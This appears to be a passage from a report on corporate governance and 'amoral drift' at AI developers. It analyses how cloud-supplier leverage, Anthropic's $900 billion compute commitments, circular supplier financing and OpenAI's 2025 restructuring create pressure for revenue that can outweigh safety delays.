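A threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's servers would now be hard to believe, because carrying it out would do Microsoft great harm. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026. This was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that attributes about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

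OpenAI also owes Microsoft money. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6 billion at the end of it, about three months of payments at the year's average rate. If Microsoft stopped OpenAI from operating, it might never collect the debt, and its OpenAI stock could lose most of its value.

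Future orders matter even more. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that the value of what its customers had contracted for but not yet received rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December. Microsoft doesn't attribute the rise to OpenAI, but the $250 billion agreement with OpenAI dates from that quarter. By June 2026 the total was $678 billion, and OpenAI accounted for about a third of it if most of its order was still outstanding.

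Microsoft could recover some of the loss by renting the servers to others. In July 2024 it told investors that it did not have enough AI capacity to meet demand, so it could probably have found other customers quickly. This would be much harder if demand for AI fell, since few other customers could take over an order of $250 billion. A cloud provider therefore has the most leverage when computing power is scarce, and a large customer can gain the advantage when there is a surplus.

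Smaller threats remain credible. Microsoft could be slow to deliver extra capacity, give its own products priority when chips are scarce, or refuse to change a contract. Any of these could hurt OpenAI without destroying it. Microsoft had also paid only $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment by June 2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawil ile zarobil na wspolpracy z OpenAI*. The remaining $1.1 billion would have mattered a great deal to OpenAI in 2019, but it is small compared with Amazon's $50 billion.

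### Whether several suppliers solve the problem

Using two clouds reduces the cost of leaving either. In the earlier example, a developer that runs half its work with the second provider has already adapted its software, so its only remaining switching cost might be the delay. If it could also cut the cost of that delay from $100 million to $50 million, its current provider could charge at most $350 million, down from $450 million.

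Competition for AI developers also restrains cloud providers. In an internal document quoted in the FTC report, one provider wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it risked missing the chance to learn how to build and run such systems. Another wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. These concerns give providers reason to offer good terms, and exploiting a customer that could not easily leave would deter others.

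Having more suppliers does not necessarily reduce the pressure for profit. Amazon has less power over OpenAI than Microsoft had in 2023, but OpenAI now has two large suppliers that may both own substantial stakes and expect very large orders. The two compete for OpenAI's spending, and both gain if its business grows. If OpenAI's directors wanted to slow down for safety reasons, neither supplier could halt the company's operations alone, but both might object.

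### Antitrust scrutiny

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* states that Microsoft "was required to" do this, which seems too strong, since press reports at the time described it as a move to head off scrutiny. Losing the non-voting seat changed little, because OpenAI said it would keep sharing information with Microsoft, and Microsoft remained its cloud provider.

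Competition law is poorly suited to protecting a company's mission. A regulator may object if a cloud provider shuts out rival developers or uses confidential information against them, but it has no general power to stop a supplier from pressing a customer to make more money. The future of the FTC's work is also unclear. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) noted that the significance of the agency's report under the Trump administration was uncertain.

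Still, regulatory scrutiny makes it harder for a cloud provider to take full control of its AI partner by buying it. Some of the companies the FTC studied had considered the possibility of such a purchase. A large provider that tried it would face a long investigation, which is one reason to rely on contracts and minority stakes.

### What a supplier wants from its customer

A supplier can earn money from a developer in several ways, which create different pressures. Weiss points out that caps on shareholders' profits do not cover what a shareholder earns through commercial contracts. While OpenAI's caps were in force, they did not limit what Microsoft could earn by selling the company computing power.

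A supplier that mainly wants sales cares about how much computing power the developer uses. It may not mind a six-month safety programme if the tests keep its servers busy, but it loses money if the developer cancels a popular product. It may also support a product that loses money for the developer. Suppose OpenAI launches a service that brings in $1 billion a year and costs $1.1 billion to run. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 per cent of the revenue, or $200 million, so OpenAI loses $300 million. Microsoft's 27 per cent share of that loss is $81 million, which leaves Microsoft $119 million ahead before counting any profit on the servers.

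The cap on revenue payments will eventually weaken this motive, because once OpenAI has paid the full amount, Microsoft receives no revenue share from further sales. Until then, the 2030 end date gives Microsoft a reason to prefer earlier sales, unless it expects OpenAI to reach the cap anyway.

A supplier that wants access to models may push for an early release so that it can put the new model in its own products, but it also has to answer to its own customers if the model behaves badly. If the supplier's own models improve enough, it may see the developer as a competitor and have little interest in the developer's growth. One developer already felt a "competitive threat" from its cloud partner, according to a document in the FTC report.

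Large orders and unpaid bills can make a supplier more cautious than an ordinary shareholder. The risky launch in the earlier example raised the company's value by $2.4 billion on average, but had a 40 per cent chance of failing. An investor with 27 per cent of the shares would gain $648 million on average and support the launch. If that investor were also the company's cloud provider, and expected $3 billion of profit from a contract that it would lose if the launch failed, it would lose an average of $1.2 billion on the contract. It would therefore oppose the launch unless success would add more than $920 million to its profit from the contract.

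Microsoft owns stock in OpenAI and also sells it computing power. It therefore has reason to want OpenAI to take profitable risks, but also to survive and keep buying. It might support a cautious board that opposed a reckless launch, but oppose that board if caution meant using far fewer servers for years.

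## How purchase commitments and supplier financing create a need for revenue

An AI company that has ordered computing power years in advance needs money to pay for it, even if no supplier threatens the company. Many of these orders are take-or-pay commitments, under which the buyer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses what it ordered. The company must earn the money from customers or raise it from investors and lenders, who provide it more readily to companies that are growing fast.

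Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may decide that a safety measure is worth a lower share price. But even if they would rather grow slowly, the company still has to pay what it owes under signed contracts, because suppliers can sue for the money.

Anthropic had to disclose the main terms of these contracts before it listed its shares in November 2026, so its filings are the best evidence of how much pressure they create to earn revenue.

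### What Anthropic has promised to pay

An amendment filed on 10 November put Anthropic's total commitments at $900.9 billion. Nearly all of this is for computing power and infrastructure. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

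After the first 12 months, the yearly bill therefore rises to an average of about $117 billion until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Computing power and infrastructure cost it 58% of that revenue. To keep that proportion while paying $117 billion a year, it would need yearly revenue of about $200 billion, about three times as much.

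Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the strictest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum that Anthropic owes each company, regardless of how much it uses.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
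| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | Serious breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

These minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31 per cent of the total. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, even if it spent less because its board decided to serve fewer customers.

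Anthropic can leave some of its other contracts more easily. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, by 2029. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Other commitments depend on whether the supplier can find money or a site. For example, $34.9 billion of the order from Lambda, a smaller cloud provider, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

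*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments were conditional or could be cancelled. Only $4.3 billion of that fell within the first 12 months, when Anthropic expected to pay a total of $69.8 billion, so it could avoid about 6 per cent of the first year's payments.

Contracts that are easy to cancel create less need for revenue, but they leave the customer more exposed to its supplier. The SpaceXAI agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, more than the average minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, yet SpaceXAI could withdraw all of it at three months' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk wrote in May 2026 that the short term of the original deal was "our request, not Anthropic's". A long contract protects a developer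 from hold-up but commits it to a fixed bill.

### Why the company signed

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to provide. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

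Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by offering discounts to business customers who commit to minimum purchases over several years. These commitments make its income more predictable, but Anthropic must then serve those customers for years.

Ordering late would have been expensive too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this was one of two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

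Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little computing power and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

This is a sensible precaution, but Amodei described it before Anthropic signed its 2026 agreements with Google and Amazon, which account for most of the fixed minimums. It also relies on a forecast of customer demand, so it protects the company mainly against weak demand and gives little protection if the board decides to sell less.

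Future directors will be bound by contracts that their predecessors were free to refuse. The contract with Amazon, for example, runs until 2036. A mission-driven company can therefore commit itself to fast growth while its directors are confident that growth is safe, and still owe the money if they later decide it isn't.

### What it costs to delay a model

Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 come to about $194 million a day. The table compares this with the company's average daily revenue and other costs in the third quarter of 2026, excluding the charge for matching donations.

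| | Average per day |
|---|---|
| Commitments due | $193.7 million |
| Other operating costs | $61.5 million |
| Revenue | $184.3 million |
| Shortfall | $70.9 million |

At this level, revenue would not even cover the commitments. If Anthropic had no savings and its existing products stopped growing, it would have to borrow or raise money to delay a profitable new model by even a day.

Growth could close the gap quickly. Cape Fear Advisors project revenue of $81.7 billion over the next four quarters if growth keeps slowing, and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. Commitments and other costs at the rates in the table total $93 billion, which would leave Anthropic about $11 billion short in the first case and with a surplus of about $100 billion in the second. But both projections extend growth that Anthropic achieved while regularly releasing new models, so neither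 is a good guide to what would happen if it stopped releasing them.

Take-or-pay contracts also raise the cost of each delay. Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $50 million a day and use $29 million a day of computing power, the same 58 cents per dollar of revenue as in the third quarter. The board wants another six months of safety tests. If Anthropic rented servers by the day, it could wait until launch to rent the extra ones, and the delay would cost it $21 million a day in lost profit, or $3.8 billion over 182 days. Under a take-or-pay contract, it has to pay for the servers anyway, so the delay costs it the full $50 million a day, or $9.1 billion.

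The commitment more than doubles the cost of the same safety tests, even though nobody has threatened the board and the model's risks haven't changed.

Anthropic could offset some of this cost by using the idle servers for the safety tests themselves, or for research for which it would otherwise have bought computing power. If it used half of the spare capacity this way, the delay would cost about $6.5 billion instead of $9.1 billion. A company with too much computing power can therefore do safety research unusually cheaply, as long as it can afford to go without the revenue.

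### How far Anthropic's cash would stretch

Anthropic can afford the six-month delay in the example. On 30 September 2026 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from its share sales in November. The delay would use less than 4 per cent of the combined total of about $249 billion.

Much longer delays would also be possible. If revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would be $26 billion short in the first year, and the shortfall would grow to about $72 billion a year as larger bills fell due. Its money would still last about four years, until the autumn of 2030, compared with about two and a half years without the November share sales.

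But revenue might fall, because customers who can leave at short notice would probably move to newer models elsewhere. If revenue immediately fell by half, the $249 billion would last a little under three years. These estimates leave out taxes and borrowing, and they assume that Anthropic never uses its cancellation rights.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its listing, still had $131 billion of that, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can hold back a model without going bankrupt. For the next two or three years, its directors are under far less pressure than one would expect from the $900 billion total.

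The cash doesn't remove all the pressure. Investors paid $83 a share because they expected Anthropic to grow, and a long delay would disappoint them. Mowshowitz also expects the company to need more computing power than it has ordered, and it would have to raise the money at whatever price investors would then pay. He infers from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Pressure from its bills could explain that, but fear of losing to competitors would explain it just as well.

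### Funding that depends on revenue or chips

Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers also give it money, often on conditions that reward growth.

Google's financing terms create the most direct need for revenue. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. Access to that money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. If revenue falls below a target, Google can defer the funding linked to that target.

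A target like this can make a small loss of revenue expensive. Suppose the target is $80 billion and Anthropic is on course for $81 billion. A safety delay that costs $2 billion in sales would reduce revenue to $79 billion, and Google could postpone a payment several times larger than the lost sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic blacked out the real targets and many of the prices in the published contract.

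The conditions in other agreements concern chips and data centres:

- **Amazon** offered up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each of which becomes available when the two companies reach a target for computing capacity.
- **AMD**, which makes AI chips, agreed in July 2026 to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would buy chips that use up to two gigawatts of power under the same deal.

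Neither agreement requires Anthropic to sell more of its services, and it could in principle use all the new chips for safety research. But each step Anthropic takes towards receiving the money also adds capacity that it has to pay for.

Broadcom's loan works differently because Anthropic never receives any cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes it a fee every quarter. Instead of paying the fee right away, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes promising to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes carry 9 per cent annual interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter.

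Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9 per cent, or $1.90 billion at 13 per cent. The loan makes it easier for Anthropic to lease chips before they have earned anything, but Anthropic would then need more revenue later. Anthropic doesn't have to use it, and a company with $249 billion would have little reason to borrow at 9 per cent.

### The November share sale

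Seven technology companies bought shares directly from Anthropic when it went public. Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners had together paid about $26.0 billion at $83 a share, the same price the public paid. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Micron makes memory chips, and TSMC manufactures chips for much of the industry.

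Google paid about $10 billion of this, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $12.5 billion for the other four. The payments from Google and AMD counted toward investments they had already promised to make later, so Google's remaining offer fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's from $5 billion to $2.5 billion.

This improved Anthropic's independence because it received $12.5 billion at once, without first having to meet a revenue target or install more chips. Google can still defer $10 billion, but that is only about 4 per cent of Anthropic's cash, so missing a target would now be more an annoyance than a crisis.

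The sale also gave suppliers a larger interest in the share price. Google owned 13.4 per cent of Anthropic afterwards. Amazon did not take part but owned 14.6 per cent from earlier investments, including loans that converted into shares at the listing. (Zinner notes that both percentages are slightly too high because they leave out extra shares that Anthropic sold through its banks.) The agreements limit Amazon to 12 per cent and Google to 14.99 per cent, but each can waive its own limit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the suppliers' shares generally carry no vote.

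Amazon now has more at stake as an investor than as a supplier. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. A 1 per cent fall in the investment's value would cost Amazon about $2.4 billion. Anthropic's minimum spending averages $11 billion a year, and only part of that is profit for Amazon. Amazon might therefore accept lower sales of computing power if that made Anthropic more valuable, but a safety measure that hurt Anthropic's share price could cost Amazon far more than a small drop in those sales.

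### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Federal Trade Commission staff found one form of this, "circular spending," in earlier cloud partnerships.

In November, Google paid $10 billion for shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average $16.5 billion a year, so they would return that amount in about seven months. Google would keep the shares and record the payments as sales, though it would still have to pay to run the servers.

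In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company with $63 billion, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). The company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom will support the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the safest loans. If Anthropic stopped needing the chips and nobody else wanted them, Broadcom might have to give back part of what it earned from selling them.

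Broadcom is therefore a seller, lender, guarantor and shareholder at the same time. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the $42 billion loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). How much Broadcom would benefit from a cautious Anthropic would depend on which of these roles was worth most to it at the time.

Circular financing increases the need for revenue because it lets a company order more than its customers are yet paying for. Supplier money can cover the first few payments on a ten-year contract, but the company has to find money elsewhere for the later ones. Circular financing can also make a slowdown worse. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would have trouble paying its suppliers, who would lose sales at the same time as their investments in Anthropic lost value.

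Still, Anthropic does not depend on supplier money to keep running. The $26 billion that suppliers invested in November is less than five months of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the public paid Anthropic $91.6 billion for shares in the same week. Suppliers may also have invested simply because they think Anthropic is a good investment, since they paid the same price as buyers who had no chips to sell.

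### Whether suppliers have used their rights

The main reason not to read too much into these contracts, as Zinner argues, is that a supplier may never have used its rights to pressure Anthropic. Google, for instance, has had little opportunity to withhold money over missed revenue targets. Anthropic reports that it has historically exceeded the targets, and by the end of June it had not asked for any of the $20 billion.

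Some suppliers would also find it hard to threaten Anthropic because they depend heavily on its orders. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of these orders with each supplier's total revenue. The orders equal 1.5 per cent of revenue at Amazon, 2.1 per cent at Microsoft, about 4 per cent at Google's parent company, Alphabet, 39 per cent at Broadcom and 63 per cent at SpaceX. At Nscale, a young data centre company, they equal about 23 times revenue. Nscale could hardly afford to lose Anthropic's business, while Amazon would lose little revenue if its contract ended, although its investment in Anthropic would suffer.

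This kind of dependence can still discourage caution. If Anthropic's directors wanted to cancel a large order, they would have to consider whether the supplier would survive and whether Anthropic could get capacity from it again. The supplier might plead rather than threaten, but the directors could find pleas just as hard to ignore.

The objection is convincing against anyone who claims that Google or Amazon already steers Anthropic. It is weaker against the argument about bills, because $194 million a day comes due whether or not a supplier uses any special right. Anthropic's managers can also plan around a revenue target without hearing from Google. Better evidence would be a model that Anthropic released early, or a safety test it shortened, to meet a payment or a target. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case while the targets remain secret.

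### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI seems to have made commitments on a similar scale. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's largest contracts are about $300 billion with the cloud provider Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The comparison is only rough, because the totals count some contracts at their maximum value and Anthropic's total is well below the company's own figure of about $900 billion.

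OpenAI's commitments are much harder to assess, because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. The company has not had to make a public stock market filing, which is why those terms remain unpublished. The same tracker lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as impossible to cancel except in cases such as a serious breach. If OpenAI's contracts are as strict, its directors face a comparable need for revenue. But the $730.4 billion is closer to planned spending than to a binding obligation if OpenAI can cancel most of its contracts at little cost.

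## How repeated pressure changes a company's mission over time

OpenAI's board gave way within five days in November 2023, but amoral drift usually refers to a slower change. Pressure from staff, suppliers and investors can change a company over several years without an open revolt. Directors begin to avoid fights they expect to lose, cautious employees leave, and each round of financing brings new terms.

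### Three slow channels

A defeat can make directors less willing to resist pressure, even if it happened at another company. Suppose a board values a safety delay at 200 points. If staff or suppliers force it to back down, it loses 100 points, because some directors will have to resign. If the board thinks it has an even chance of winning, it expects to gain 50 points on average by insisting on the delay, so it insists. After watching another board lose, it puts its chances at one in five. It would now expect to lose 40 points on average by insisting, so it drops the delay.

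Nobody has threatened this board, so there is little for an outsider to find. The best evidence would be minutes or messages showing that directors considered a safety measure and dropped it because of how staff or suppliers might react. To an outsider, a board that did this would look the same as one that really agreed with management. Ben & Jerry's had a long quiet period of this kind. Fried and Reiter write that its independent directors and its owner, Unilever, settled their conflicts privately for about two decades before the arrangement broke down in public in 2021.

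Staff turnover can change a company's priorities even if no employee changes their mind. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 300 put safety first. Each year a fifth of the safety-first employees leave in frustration, a tenth of everyone else leaves, and 15 per cent of all replacements put safety first. After three years the company has about 200 such employees. Fast hiring speeds this up, because recruits soon outnumber the people who joined for the original mission. Signs of this turnover would include resignations clustered around particular decisions, safety teams that shrink or close, and different answers in staff surveys from longer-serving and newer employees.

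Safeguards removed during financing tend not to be restored. An investor can make removing a safeguard a condition of investing. Later investors then treat its absence as normal, and few would pay extra to bring it back. These changes are the easiest to trace because the conditions are in signed, dated contracts.

### OpenAI's new board and the departures of 2024

Staff and suppliers helped to change OpenAI's directors, which is their best-documented influence on the company's later course. The employees' letter demanded that the old board resign, and Microsoft vetoed at least two possible replacements. Of the eight directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure*, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were on the board before the crisis.

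This makes later decisions harder to interpret. The new board unanimously approved the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Even if no employee or supplier asked for those terms, employees and suppliers had helped remove three directors who might have voted against the terms. But one of the three, Sutskever, told the court in 2026 that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026), so it is far from certain that he would have opposed them.

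Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then broke up the team. Fried and Reiter write that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

These researchers were scarce and highly paid, yet their departures did not change OpenAI's direction the way the threat of mass resignation had. One likely reason is that employees' leverage depends on what stops when they leave. A company can still release products on time after losing researchers who work on the long-term control of AI, but it may have nothing new to sell if the people who train its next model resign. Equity-paid staff can therefore have very unequal power, and those closest to revenue probably have the most.

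The departures fit the pattern of gradual staff turnover, particularly as OpenAI has grown from about 770 employees in November 2023 to thousands, but they are weak evidence that equity caused the turnover. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" could apply equally to a company that paid everyone in cash but was competing with Google for customers.

### What investors demanded in 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The plan would have ended the control that OpenAI gave the nonprofit in 2019.

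OpenAI gave investors' needs as the main reason for changing its structure. It wrote that investors wanted to back the company but, for sums this large, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a restriction deliberately built into the existing structure.

The funding agreements support this explanation. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured. According to PYMNTS, investors had made a total of roughly $19 billion conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025, and OpenAI could have lost some of that money altogether.

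OpenAI also told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of its unusual governance, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Obsolete notes the tension between this claim and a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in its October 2024 round. Both can be true, since some investors may have declined while others competed for shares. But OpenAI was defending its restructuring plan in that letter, so the conditions attached to the money are better evidence than its account of investors who declined.

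Employees and suppliers are much less visible as a cause. OpenAI says its new structure helps it "attract and retain the talent" it needs, so recruitment was part of its case for the restructuring. Ordinary uncapped stock is also worth more to employees than a capped claim. But the employees who took a public position were mostly former ones, and they opposed the plan. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft gained a great deal in return, but it was bargaining over a restructuring that OpenAI and its newer investors already wanted.

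### The partial reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (OpenAI, 2025). Both states supervise the nonprofit as a charity, and by January California was already investigating whether OpenAI was protecting its charitable assets (The Markup, 2025).

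Regulators probably did the most to cause the reversal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has every reason to credit itself, but OpenAI's account matches the press release.

OpenAI's managers may have had a reason of their own. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to block a hostile takeover, while Musk was trying to buy control of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter against the restructuring, cites this report in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It warns that if the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to choose the company's board will protect them from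 large shareholders and do little for the mission.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion even though the nonprofit would stay in charge of OpenAI. SoftBank may have cared more about receiving ordinary stock than about removing the nonprofit, or it may have expected the nonprofit to interfere too rarely for its control to matter.

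### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Gioino writes that the Foundation "ceded 74% control", but 74 per cent is the share that others own, and the Foundation still appoints every director.

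The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares |
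| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No special right |

The attorneys general obtained most of the protections in the last column as conditions for not objecting. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director must also serve only on the Foundation's board.

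OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires yearly public reports on progress toward the mission, regular meetings with the attorney general's staff, and 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission. It also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties, and mentions the thousands of jobs the company provides there. California regulates OpenAI but also benefits from its growth, which gives the state a mild version of the conflict of interest that a supplier with shares has.

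Not For Private Gain calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. That would be expected if directors avoided fights they would lose or if they thought the company was doing well, and Weissman's evidence does not show which was the case. The dismissal of Altman is an exception, since the nonprofit's board did then try to impose its judgement.

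The Foundation's work since the restructuring partly resembles the December 2024 plan. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI. During the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer told the jury that the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial began and mainly made grants (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). He was arguing his client's case, but a foundation with few staff would struggle to check the safety of models that thousands of people are building.

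### The end of the profit caps

The attorneys general did not stop OpenAI from removing the caps on investors' and employees' profits. Altman said in May 2025 that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

Competition for funding is a better argument for removing a cap on investors' returns than competition that limits profits. When Anthropic and others offer stock with no cap, a company that limits its investors' returns has to give them something else in exchange. The same applies to employees with several job offers. The argument about profits is that if competition keeps them modest, few investors will ever reach the cap, so the public loses little when it is removed. But investors would also have gained little, yet they had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the change.

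What the nonprofit lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to a total of $1 trillion, an invented figure, since OpenAI has not published the real limits. The nonprofit's claim on profits would then have compared with its new 26 per cent as follows, leaving aside its small earlier stake and its right to extra shares:

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent |
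|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit receives more under the new arrangement unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. But OpenAI had designed the old arrangement's caps for the case where it became extraordinarily profitable.

The exchange also changed the Foundation's interests. A 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value now costs it about $1.3 billion. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. The Foundation's old claim on profits above the caps also rewarded enormous success, but the new stake has a market value that changes with every funding round. The directors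 who can halt a release will therefore know roughly what a delay costs their charity. They do not receive this money themselves, but the stake can still affect their decisions much as equity affects an employee's.

Investors clearly wanted the profit caps removed, and OpenAI's managers agreed. Employees and Microsoft gained from the change, but nobody has published evidence that either demanded it.

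### Changes in the wording of the mission

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return, so there is a dated record of the wording. Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

- **2016:** OpenAI aims to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to share its plans openly.
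- **2018:** It drops the sentence about openness.
- **2020:** "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity".
- **2021:** OpenAI no longer wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" but to develop and deploy it itself.
- **2022:** It adds that its AI should benefit humanity "safely".
- **2024:** One sentence replaces the whole statement: OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

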